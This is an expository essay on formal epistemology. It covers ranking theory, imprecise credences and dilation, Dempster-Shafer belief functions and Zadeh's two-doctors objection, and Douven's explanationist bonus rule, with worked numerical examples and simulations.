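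Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, studies people who always adopt the strongest stable beliefs that their current credences allow. This policy tracks conditionalisation but violates the AGM postulates. For example, suppose your credences that each of three suspects is guilty are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the threshold for belief is 1/2. You have no stable belief about who did it. If you then learn that the third is innocent, your credence in the first rises to 0.57, and you believe that the first did it. That belief doesn't follow from your old beliefs and the evidence, so it breaks Inclusion. To keep Inclusion, Leitgeb has to let beliefs depend on more than current credences. Someone who started with credences of 0.57 and 0.43 in the first two suspects could believe that the first did it, but you could not, because you reached the same credences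 by eliminating the third.

Accuracy arguments favour dropping Preservation. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, argues for a version of Greaves and Wallace's theorem about outright beliefs: the plan with the best expected score is to believe, on learning E, whatever now has a high enough credence conditional on E. If a true belief scores 1, a false one −4, and having no belief 0, then keeping your belief about the library when the lights are off has an expected score of 0.625 − 4 × 0.375 = −0.875, so you would do better to plan to drop it. This argument assumes that all that matters about beliefs is whether each one is true. The same assumption leads to the inconsistent beliefs about lottery tickets, so defenders of AGM theory will reject it.

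### Ranking theory

Ranking theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed in the 1980s, gives outright beliefs degrees of firmness without using probabilities. A rank is a whole number that measures how firmly you disbelieve something, with 0 meaning that you don't disbelieve it. Every possible world has a rank, and at least one has rank 0. The rank of a proposition A, written κ(A), is the lowest rank of any world where A is true. You believe A if its negation has a rank above 0, and that rank is how firmly you believe it.

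These rules make beliefs closed under logic. If not-A and not-B both have ranks above 0, then so does "not-A or not-B", because its rank is the lower of the two. So anyone who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

κ(A|E) = κ(A & E) − κ(E).

When you learn E, you also need to say how firmly you now believe it. If the firmness is n, you lower the ranks of the worlds where E is true by the same amount, so that the lowest is 0, and shift the ranks of the other worlds by a common amount, so that their lowest is n. This leaves the ranks conditional on E and on not-E unchanged, just as Jeffrey's rule leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged.

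Suppose the three possibilities for the library have ranks 0, 1 and 2.

| Possibility | At first | "Lights off", firmness 3 | "Lights on", firmness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, lights on | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Open, lights off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Closed, lights off | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At first, you believe with firmness 2 that the library is open. Unlike in the version with credences, you also believe the lights are on, so seeing that they are off contradicts one of your beliefs. After the update, you believe with firmness 3 that the lights are off, and you still believe the library is open, but only with firmness 1. If you then discover that you were looking at the wrong building and return to believing with firmness 1 that the lights are on, you regain your original ranks. You can also withdraw a belief by updating on its negation with firmness 0.

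Huber's *Belief Revision II* (2013) explains how ranking theory solves the problem of repeated revision. AGM theory starts with a belief set and an ordering but gives you only a new belief set, so you may not know how to revise your beliefs on the next piece of evidence. Ranking theory always gives you a full set of ranks. Suppose you learn that the library's lights are off, and a librarian then tells you that it is never open with its lights off. If you learned "lights off" with firmness 3, the remaining possibilities have ranks 3 and 1, so you conclude that the library is closed. If you learned it with firmness 1, both have rank 1, and you suspend judgement. Your outright beliefs before the librarian spoke would have been the same in both cases, so the belief set alone couldn't determine what you should conclude.

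### Can ranks use statistics?

Ranks behave like orders of magnitude of probability. Suppose each step in rank makes a possibility 1,000 times less probable. Then ranks 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of about 0.999, 0.001 and 0.000001, and conditionalising on "lights off" leaves your credence that the library is open at about 0.999, so the belief survives on a threshold view too. But probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 are of the same order of magnitude, so all three possibilities would have rank 0 and you would have no belief about whether the library was open. The conflict over Preservation therefore arises from differences in probability that are too small for ranks to represent.

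Ranks stop behaving like probabilities when we combine many possibilities, because small probabilities add up and ranks don't. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, suggest that ranking theory solves the lottery paradox by letting you disbelieve that any given ticket will win while still believing that one will. But if the proposition that a ticket will win had a rank above 0 for every ticket, the proposition that some ticket will win would also have a rank above 0, and you would believe that none will. So if you treat the tickets alike, you must give rank 0 to each ticket's winning, and you can't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. In Go and Anderson's six experiments, people hardly ever disbelieved both a proposition and its negation, except in a lottery. When judging "A or B", they tended to average the two ranks instead of taking the lower one.

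A more serious objection is that ranks can't make proper use of statistical data. Suppose a coin is either fair or has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. If it is fair, heads and tails should have the same rank, which must be 0 because one of them has to happen. If it is biased, heads is more likely and should have rank 0, while tails has a rank of 0 or more. Heads has rank 0 on both hypotheses, so it can't favour either, and tails can only count against the bias. If the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, then under ranking theory the result either favours neither hypothesis or favours the fair coin. Under probability theory, the same result favours the biased coin by more than 500 million to one.

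A defender could replace ranks with exact logarithms of probabilities, which would record the small advantage each head gives to the biased coin. But these logarithms don't follow the rule that the rank of "A or B" is the lower of the ranks of A and B, and without that rule, beliefs are no longer closed under logic. Spohn prefers to keep ranks separate from probabilities. Someone could then use credences for statistics and ranks for what to take for granted, but they would still need to connect the two. Because ranking theory satisfies both Inclusion and Preservation, Lin and Kelly's theorem implies that no sensible rule for deriving beliefs from credences will keep the ranks and the credences in agreement as evidence comes in.

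## Is a single probability for each proposition too precise?

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes compared two urns. You know that half the balls in the first are white and half are black. The second also holds only white and black balls, but you don't know the proportions, and you have no more reason to expect one colour than the other. Your credence that a ball drawn at random will be white is 0.5 in both cases, yet you know much more about the first urn. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its *weight*. He thought new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability of the conclusion.

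A Bayesian can represent the difference between the urns through your conditional credences. Suppose the second urn is large and you treat every proportion as equally probable. If you draw ten balls, replacing each one, and all are white, your credence that the next is white should rise to about 11/12. For the first urn, it should stay at 0.5.

But this difference doesn't affect the first draw. If someone offers you $100 for drawing a white ball and lets you choose the urn, both urns have the same expected value, although many people would prefer the first. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices in which such a preference conflicts with every assignment of single credences. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions.

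| | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. For someone who maximises expected value, the first preference requires a higher credence in red than in blue, and the second requires the opposite. Together, the two preferences also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn.

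These choices are weak evidence against single credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than people thought. It also describes Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's suggestion that people choose this way because they habitually suspect that whoever offers a bet has an advantage.

A better argument, made by Isaac Levi, Mark Kaplan and James Joyce, is that some evidence doesn't justify an exact credence. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Elga imagines a stranger taking a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help you choose one. Elga still argues that credences should be exact, for reasons discussed below.

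### Sets of probabilities

On the usual account of imprecise credences, a set of probability functions represents your opinion. Joyce compares the set to a committee, each of whose members has an exact credence in every proposition. The lowest credence any member has in a proposition is the proposition's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. For Keynes's first urn, every member has a credence of 0.5 in white. For the second urn, the members' credences might range from 0 to 1.

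In Ellsberg's urn, every probability function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probabilities they give blue range from 0 to 2/3. Suppose you value each bet at the lowest expected value that any of these functions gives it, which I will call the worst-case rule. Then bets 1 and 3 are each worth $33, bet 2 is worth nothing, and bet 4 is worth $67. You therefore prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, and no single probability function could produce both preferences.

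A set of probability functions contains more information than the range of values it gives each proposition. If you know nothing about a coin's bias, your credences in heads and in tails may both range from 0 to 1, but in every function in the set they add up to 1. Exact credences can also lead to imprecise ones. If your credence is 0.6 in one proposition and 0.7 in another, and you have no idea how they are related, your credence that both are true can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6.

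A set of probability functions can also treat equal ranges of a square's side alike and equal ranges of its area alike, which no single function could do in the earlier example. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler considers this limitation a more serious problem for single credences than Ellsberg's choices.

When you learn something, you discard any member of the set that gave it zero credence and conditionalise the rest on it. In the earlier two-urn example, where a black ball triples the odds on urn A, suppose your credences in A range from 0.2 to 0.8. After one black ball, they range from 0.43 to 0.92. After 15 black balls and 5 white ones, they are all above 0.9999.

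### Separate buying and selling prices

The Dutch book argument assumes that you have one fair price for each ticket, at which you would either buy or sell. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Peter Walley built a general theory on separate buying and selling prices in 1991. If your lower probability for rain is 0.4 and your upper probability is 0.6, you will pay up to $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, sell one for $60 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

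Suppose you would pay up to $60 for the rain ticket and up to $25 for the no-rain ticket. These prices add up to only $85, but a bookie could profit from this only by buying both tickets from you at those prices, and you aren't offering to sell them for that. You would sell the rain ticket for $75, since selling it at that price is the same bet as buying the no-rain ticket for $25. With either bet, you lose $25 if it rains and gain $75 if it doesn't. However, someone who *paid* $75 for one ticket and $30 for the other would be certain to lose $5.

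Half of the additivity axiom still holds in the same way. If you would pay $30 for a ticket on a red ball and $30 for one on a white ball, you should be willing to pay at least $60 for a ticket on "red or white", which pays the same as the pair. But you may be willing to pay $70. To exploit that, a bookie would have to buy the separate tickets from you for less than $70 in total, and you might refuse to sell at that price.

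The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives the general result. Suppose that you accept every bet that is sure to win and none that is sure to lose, and that bets you accept stay acceptable when you combine them or multiply the stakes. Then your buying prices are the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions. The set has a single member only if we add de Finetti's assumption that whenever you refuse one side of a bet, you will take the other.

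The betting argument supports only this weaker norm unless we can justify de Finetti's assumption, and it is hard to see how consistency could do that. Someone who won't buy or sell a ticket on Keynes's second urn for $50 isn't exposed to any loss. Buying and selling prices don't fully determine a person's opinion, though. A set whose only credences in rain are 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same prices for rain as one that also includes every number between them.

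Jon Williamson, who chooses single credences as close to even as the evidence allows, objects that separate buying and selling prices are little guide to someone's opinion, because they might refuse all but extremely favourable bets out of caution. But single prices can mislead too. Kaplan argued in 1983 that if you say 0.8 only because someone made you choose a number, it doesn't follow that you had any reason to choose 0.8. Williamson is right that a wide gap between prices can have causes other than imprecise opinion. This makes prices a poor measure of opinion, but it doesn't show that people's opinions are exact.

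Defenders of sets have a harder time adapting the accuracy argument. Suppose we score the inaccuracy of the set of all credences in heads from 0 to 1. A single credence of 0.5 has a squared distance from the truth of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. If we score the set at 0.3 both ways, the credence of 0.5 is sure to be more accurate. If we score it at 0.2, the set is sure to be more accurate, even for someone who knows the coin is fair. If we score it at 0.25, the two are equally accurate. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved more generally that no numerical measure of inaccuracy for imprecise credences is strictly proper.

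A defender of using sets of probabilities can deny that one number should measure the accuracy of a whole set, since its members differ in accuracy. This is consistent with the view that not all opinions are best estimates, but it gives up the simple comparison that the accuracy argument depended on. Jennifer Carr and Jason Konek have proposed other ways to score sets, but there is no settled replacement.

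### Learning from ignorance

If you represent knowing nothing by credences that range from 0 to 1, you can't learn. Suppose your credences in urn A take every value from 0 to 1, and you draw a black ball. The credence of 0.25 rises to 0.5, and the credence of 0.0034 rises to 0.01. Some credence moves to each value from 0 to 1, so your range stays the same, even after a thousand black balls. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

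Walley accepted that someone who starts out completely ignorant, with a probability range from 0 to 1, remains so after updating on evidence, and said that people should start with slightly narrower ranges. Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would change the updating rule to drop probability functions that made the evidence very improbable.

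In 1996 Walley proposed a set that starts out ignorant about the next observation but still learns. In effect, it combines all the priors in Carnap's formula that have the same λ but different starting credences. With λ = 2, after n draws from Keynes's second urn, m of them white, your credence that the next is white ranges from

m / (n + 2) to (m + 2) / (n + 2).

Before any draws, the probability that the next ball is white ranges from 0 to 1 across the set. After one white ball, the range is 1/3 to 1, and after a hundred white balls and no black ones, it is 0.98 to 1. The wide initial range seems right for ignorance, and the narrowing seems right for learning. But every member of the set uses the same λ, so you need a definite view about how fast to learn, and the problem of the priors remains as a problem about which set to choose.

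Sets of probabilities can also seem falsely precise. If 0.1 is too exact as a credence in toothpaste, it may be too exact as the bottom of a range. We could use sets of sets, or give each member of a set a probability of being right, but averaging over those probabilities would take us back to a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends stopping at sets on practical grounds, just as someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the Moon's gravity. This defense is reasonable if sets are a model of opinion, but less so if the objection to single credences was that rational opinion has no exact boundaries.

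### Dilation

In 2010 Roger White, whose defense of the principle of indifference was discussed in an earlier section, described a case in which learning something makes credences less precise. Suppose you know nothing about a proposition X, so your credences in it range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She paints over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with "X" facing up.

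Before you looked, every member had a credence of 0.5 in heads. But if "X" is facing up, the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. So each member's credence in heads should now equal its credence in X.

| Member's credence in X | Credence in heads before | After seeing "X" | After seeing "not X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

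Your credence in heads has widened from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, which statisticians call dilation. White objects that seeing "X" seems irrelevant to how the coin landed, since you know nothing about X. He also argues that dilation violates Reflection. You know in advance that your credences in heads will range from 0 to 1 whichever side lands up, so by Reflection they should already span that range, even though you know the coin is fair.

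Joyce replies to the first objection that the evidence is irrelevant only for a member whose credence in X is exactly 0.5. Suppose there are a thousand such coins, each with its own proposition, and nine tenths of the propositions are true. Then about nine tenths of the coins that show the "X" side will have landed heads. So the side facing up is evidence about how a coin landed, but what you can infer from it depends on how many of the propositions are true, which you don't know.

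The table suggests a reply to the second objection. In each row, the present credence of 0.5 is the average of the two possible later credences, so each member of the set satisfies Reflection. The set's two possible later states have the same range but are different opinions, since a member that is confident of heads in one is confident of tails in the other. The set appears to violate Reflection only if we describe it by its range.

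However, dilation can give you a reason to avoid free evidence. Suppose that after the toss, you can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. If you don't look, the ticket's expected value is $50 under every member, so you buy it. If you look, its expected value ranges from $0 to $100 across the members, so you refuse it under the worst-case rule. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $10 not to look, although looking is free. This means that I. J. Good's theorem, that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation, fails for people who follow this rule. Good acknowledged the problem in 1974, after Levi and Seidenfeld had told him of an example.

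Dilation also makes it harder to measure the weight of evidence by the width of a range, an approach that Keynes's urns might suggest. You know more after the toss, but your range is wider. Ranges also widen when evidence conflicts. If one witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one says that it favours tails, your range may be wide even though you have plenty of evidence.

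Imprecise credences also conflict with AGM theory. In *Conditioning Accept-Desirability Models in the Context of AGM-like Belief Change*, Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos (2025) treat a person's opinions as the bets they accept or reject. They found that conditioning such opinions can violate the two postulates that require you to simply add new evidence to your beliefs when it is consistent with them. They connect this with dilation, where, for example, seeing "X" doesn't contradict your judgement that a ticket on heads is worth $50, but you lose that judgement anyway. When every conditional credence is a single number, their method satisfies all the postulates.

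### Elga's two bets

Elga's own argument is about action. In his example, you learn that someone is about to offer you two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other, and that your opinion about H won't change in between.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

Suppose you are offered two bets on H, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. Someone who cares only about expected money and has a single credence in H will accept A if that credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so they will always accept at least one. But suppose your credences in H range from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Levi's rule allows you to choose any option that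 is best according to some credence in that range, so you may refuse A and then refuse B, although taking both would have guaranteed you $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets. You could act on the midpoint of your range, 0.45, but then you must value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, which seems as arbitrary as a credence of exactly 0.45. Or refusing A could narrow your credences to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that you would then accept B. But by the same reasoning, choosing to wear a raincoat would make you more confident of rain. Finally, you could plan to take B if you refuse A. Elga replies that B's consequences are the same whether or not you have refused A, so if you care only about money, that refusal shouldn't affect your decision about B.

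The last point can also help the other side. If your earlier refusal is irrelevant, then refusing B doesn't mean turning down a sure $5, because by then nobody is offering it. Chandler notes that you never choose between taking both bets and taking neither. If someone offered both as a package, every member would value it at $5, and you would have to accept. Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both when they come separately, and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend the same view. Bradley and Steele add that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be ranked or are exactly equal in value, which seems too strong.

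Chandler also proves that the worst-case rule never leads you to refuse both bets if you foresee how you will choose later. Suppose your credences in H range from 0 to 1. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, since B alone could lose you $10, and you will end up with nothing. If you accept A, you will also accept B, because B turns a possible loss of $10 into a sure gain of $5. You foresee this, so you accept A. The more permissive rules, such as Levi's, can lead you to refuse both bets even with this foresight.

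In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga accepted that the worst-case rule escapes his argument, but pointed out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the example of the ticket on the painted coin. So someone with imprecise credences may have to choose between a rule that lets them miss a sure gain and one that can make them avoid free evidence. A person with a single credence avoids both problems, but must choose a number that the evidence doesn't support over nearby numbers.

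### Masses and beliefs

Arthur Dempster in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer in 1976 developed another theory that doesn't require one number for each proposition. In Dempster–Shafer theory, you divide a total mass of 1 among *sets* of possibilities. Mass on a set supports the claim that the truth is somewhere in that set, without favoring any member. The belief in A, Bel(A), is the total mass on sets in which A is true in every possibility. The plausibility of A, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets in which A is true in at least one possibility. So Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A).

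In the third case in the table, a friend who has seen the ball tells you it is white. You are 80 per cent sure that she is reliable, and if she isn't, her report is no evidence of the ball's colour.

| | Mass on {white} | Mass on {black} | Mass on {white, black} | Bel(white) | Pl(white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes's first urn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keynes's second urn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
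| Friend's report | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

To combine independent pieces of evidence, you use Dempster's rule. Take one set from each piece of evidence, multiply their masses, and give the product to the possibilities the two sets share. Do this for every pair, discard the products of pairs that share nothing, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. In symbols, for any non-empty set A,

m(A) = [sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K),

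where K is the total you discarded.

Suppose a second friend, whom you think 60 per cent likely to be reliable, tells you that the ball is black. The product for {white} and {black} is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and you discard it because the ball can't be both. That leaves 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 on {white}, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on {black} and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 on {white, black}. Dividing these by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. So your belief that the ball is white is 0.62, and the plausibility that it is white is 0.77.

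### Two doctors

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published what became the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The rule multiplies their masses for the tumour, the only diagnosis they share, to get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It then discards the other 0.9999 and rescales. This makes the tumour certain, with a mass of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

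The same thing happens in ordinary probability theory. Suppose you start with a credence of 1/3 in each illness and see the results of two independent tests, with these likelihoods:

| | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the first result | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood of the second result | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Posterior | 0 | 0 | 1 |

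Here the conclusion is correct, because the first result rules out concussion and the second rules out meningitis, so only a tumour is left, however unlikely the results were. Zadeh's example seems absurd because we don't believe either doctor could rule out the other's diagnosis.

We can put that doubt into the masses. If we think each doctor has a 5 per cent chance of being unreliable, we multiply each of their masses by 0.95 and put the remaining 0.05 on the set of all three illnesses. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.48 to meningitis, 0.48 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour, and leaves 0.03 on the whole set. The original problem therefore came from the zeros rather than from Dempster's rule.

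Zadeh was right that rescaling hides how strongly the doctors disagreed, since the final mass of 1 doesn't show that you discarded 0.9999. But conditionalisation also hides how much was discarded. When the evidence is very improbable on every hypothesis you have considered, as with the food inspector's five positive tests, it is sensible to look for another. Dempster's rule also requires independent evidence. If both doctors had read the same scan, multiplying their masses would count it twice.

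### Where the two theories differ

Every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* notes. The set contains every probability function that results from dividing each mass among the possibilities it covers. For the first friend's report alone, credences in white range from 0.8 to 1. If all the mass is on single possibilities, the set has only one member, and the belief function is that probability function. Learning E for certain by Dempster's rule is then the same as conditionalising.

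The reverse isn't true, because some sets of probability functions have no matching belief function. In White's coin example, your credence in heads before the toss is 0.5, and so is your credence that "X" will land up, but your credence that both will happen ranges from 0 to 0.5. A matching belief function would have to put half its mass on sets of outcomes that guarantee heads, and half on sets that guarantee "X" up. No mass could be on sets that guarantee both, because your lower probability for both is 0. All the mass would then be on sets that guarantee at least one of the two, so "heads or 'X' up" would have a belief of 1, but its lower probability is only 0.5.

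A belief function and a set of probability functions that agree may disagree after you learn something. In the earlier example, an object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, each with a credence of 1/3, and you will learn either that it is green or that it is a sphere. Suppose you have no idea which you would learn if it is a green sphere, and you then learn that it is green.

Each member of the set has its own credence, q, that you would learn "green" if the object is a green sphere. After conditionalising on having learned "green", its credence in the green sphere is q / (1 + q), so your range is 0 to 1/2. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a mass of 1/3 covers both things you might have learned about the green sphere. When you learn "green", all of that mass stays with the green sphere, as if you had been sure to learn "green" in that case. The green sphere and the green cube each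 then have a mass of 1/2.

By the same reasoning, you would give the green sphere 1/2 if you learned "sphere". This exposes you to the Dutch strategy from that example, in which you sell a bookie a ticket on the green sphere and later buy it back for more. Someone who updates member by member avoids this loss, because their lower probability afterwards is 0 and they needn't buy the ticket back.

In general, when you learn E for certain, Dempster's rule amounts to keeping only the members of the set that made E most probable, then conditionalising those. This is an extreme form of the proposal to drop members that fit the evidence badly, and like that proposal it lets you learn from a state of ignorance. If you know nothing about the ball's colour, applying the rule to the first friend's report gives you a belief of 0.8 in white. If you instead started with a set of credences ranging from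 0 to 1 and conditionalised every member, the set would still range from 0 to 1 after the report.

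## Should a good explanation earn extra probability?

The theories in the last section replace single credences with something less precise. Other critics of Bayesianism accept single credences but object to how conditionalisation changes them. They point out that the rule has no term for explanation, although explaining the evidence well seems to count in a theory's favour.

In 1667 the Dutch fleet raided the Thames, and people in Cambridge could hear the guns. Isaac Newton announced that the Dutch had won, because the sound was getting louder, which meant the guns must be coming nearer. Douven and Schupbach (2015) use this story in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* to illustrate inference to the best explanation. Newton couldn't deduce a Dutch victory, since the English might have won and then mutinied, and there had been too few Dutch invasions to generalise from. But a Dutch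 victory explained the sound better than the alternatives.

In its simplest form, inference to the best explanation is the rule that you should believe the best available explanation of your evidence. Van Fraassen objected in 1989 that this may be only "the best of a bad lot", because the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes two revised versions of the rule. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton required the explanation to be good enough in its own right, while Theo Kuipers concluded only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its known rivals. These rules concern outright beliefs, so they needn't conflict with conditionalisation, but a rule that gives a good explanation more probability than conditionalisation does would conflict with it.

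### The bonus rule

Van Fraassen sketched a rule of this kind in order to criticise it, and Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, defends it. It has three steps:

1. Multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood.
2. Add a fixed bonus to the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence so far, or share the bonus between hypotheses that tie.
3. Divide each result by the total, so that they sum to 1.

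Without the second step, this is conditionalisation. In the two-urn example, three quarters of the balls in urn A are black, and one quarter of those in urn B are. Suppose you draw a black ball and the bonus is 0.1. Urn A gets the bonus because it makes a black ball more probable.

| | Prior × likelihood | Conditionalising | After adding the bonus | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn A | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.79 |
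| Urn B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.21 |

The order of the evidence can matter under this rule. If you put the black ball back and then draw a white one, the two urns explain the draws equally well and share the bonus, and your credence in urn A falls to 0.55. If the white ball had come first, your credence in urn A would have ended at 0.45. Conditionalising gives 0.5 either way, which seems right, because neither hypothesis makes one order more probable than the other.

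### Can the loss be avoided?

Van Fraassen argued that a rule that rewards good explanations either agrees with conditionalisation, in which case we don't need it, or departs from it and exposes its user to a Dutch strategy. Suppose you plan to use the bonus rule with the two urns. Before the draw, a bookie pays you $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the urn is A. The sale is cancelled if the ball is white. If it is black, you buy the ticket back for $79.17. You lose $4.17 if the ball is black and nothing if it is white, and a side bet on the colour turns this into a sure loss of about $2.08.

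Douven replies that an updating rule never exposes anyone to a loss by itself, since the bookie also relies on how you decide which bets to take. If you also follow a rule of looking ahead before you bet, you can see the loss coming and refuse to buy the ticket back. Pettigrew (2021) argues in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation* that looking ahead doesn't help in a similar case, and his reasoning seems to apply here too. Once you have seen the black ball, you think the ticket is worth $79.17. If the bookie offers it for $79, you expect to gain 17 cents by buying it, whatever you did earlier, so refusing would go against your own credences.

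Douven has also shown that you can avoid the loss by changing your prior. For any set of posteriors that the bonus rule recommends, some other prior gives the same posteriors by conditionalisation. In the urn example, you could start with a credence of 0.396 in "urn A and black", 0.396 in "urn B and white", and 0.104 in each of the other two possibilities. Drawing a black ball then raises your credence in urn A to 0.79 by conditionalisation alone.

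But this prior gives a credence of 0.79 to drawing a black ball from urn A, although you know the chance is 0.75, so it violates the Principal Principle. You could correct this by lowering your overall credence in black to 0.44, but then your credence in drawing a white ball from urn B would be 0.83, when that chance is also 0.75. Pettigrew proves for a similar urn that no prior can match the bonus rule and respect both chances. He adds that moving to the new prior without new evidence also violates conditionalisation and exposes you to a sure loss.

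### Coins and speed

Douven's other reply is that the loss might be worth it. You know that dining out costs more than cooking at home, but you may get something in return. He used computer simulations to find out what you gain by following the bonus rule.

Douven simulated coins whose chance of heads was 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each chance he ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses. One simulated person conditionalised on each toss, while another gave a bonus of 0.05 to the chance closest to the proportion of heads so far. Both began with equal credences in the eleven hypotheses.

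He counted the tosses it took for a person's credence in the true hypothesis to rise above 0.9, and the tosses it took for it to rise above 0.9 and stay there. The bonus rule was faster on both measures. It most often passed 0.9 around the 100th toss, whatever the bias, while conditionalising mostly took well over 100 tosses. The difference was statistically significant for every bias except 0.1.

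The bonus rule was slightly less accurate on average, by the Brier score, for most of the biases, though none of these differences was statistically significant. It loses accuracy because the bonus can go to a false hypothesis. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise the bonus goes to a false hypothesis.

In later simulations of up to 1,000 draws from an urn, Douven compared the two rules run by run. At every stage he checked, the bonus rule was more likely to have produced the more accurate credences, but when conditionalising was more accurate, its margin was much larger. One draw from our two urns gives the same pattern.

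| Brier score after one draw | Conditionalising | Bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The colour points to the right urn (3/4 of draws) | 0.125 | 0.087 |
| The colour points to the wrong urn (1/4 of draws) | 1.125 | 1.253 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.378 |

The bonus rule is more accurate three times out of four, but conditionalising is more accurate on average. Douven thinks it is reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time.

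### What the wins show

Pettigrew doubts that Douven's measure of speed, the most likely moment of success, is very informative. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, some violet and some green, and you draw and replace one at a time. One rule leaves your probabilities unchanged for the first nine draws, then at the tenth makes you certain that the number of violet balls in the urn equals the number of times you have drawn violet. If this rule ever gets the right answer, it does so at the tenth draw, so its most likely moment of success is earlier than under either of Douven's rules. But if the urn holds five violet balls, the rule is wrong about three quarters of the time, and it never recovers. The most likely moment of success is therefore a bad measure, though this doesn't show that the bonus rule is bad.

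His objection to the threshold of 0.9 is stronger. He imagines a game in which you gain a point for announcing a true hypothesis and lose one for announcing a false one. If you conditionalise and want points, you will announce a hypothesis once your credence in it passes 0.5, so a contest that makes you wait for 0.9 stops you from using your credences as you would choose. In the example of the two urns, after two black balls a person who conditionalises has a credence of exactly 0.9, and a person with a bonus of 0.1 has a credence of 0.93. If people may act only above 0.9, the second person acts sooner. But the first could act just as soon with a slightly lower threshold, and would have a better estimate of the risk.

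In Douven's most elaborate simulation, 200 doctors treat intensive-care patients. Test results arrive one at a time, the risk of death grows while the doctor waits, and a wrong treatment raises it further. Each doctor treats a patient as soon as one diagnosis has a credence above 0.9. At first 50 doctors conditionalise, while the other 150 use the bonus rule or one of two related rules, with bonuses of various sizes. After every 100 patients, the half of the doctors with the best survival rates stay on, and copies of them replace the rest. Over 100 generations, the doctors who conditionalised disappeared. The bonus rule was the most common at the end, with an average bonus of only about 0.01. Many of its users dropped out early because their bonuses were too large.

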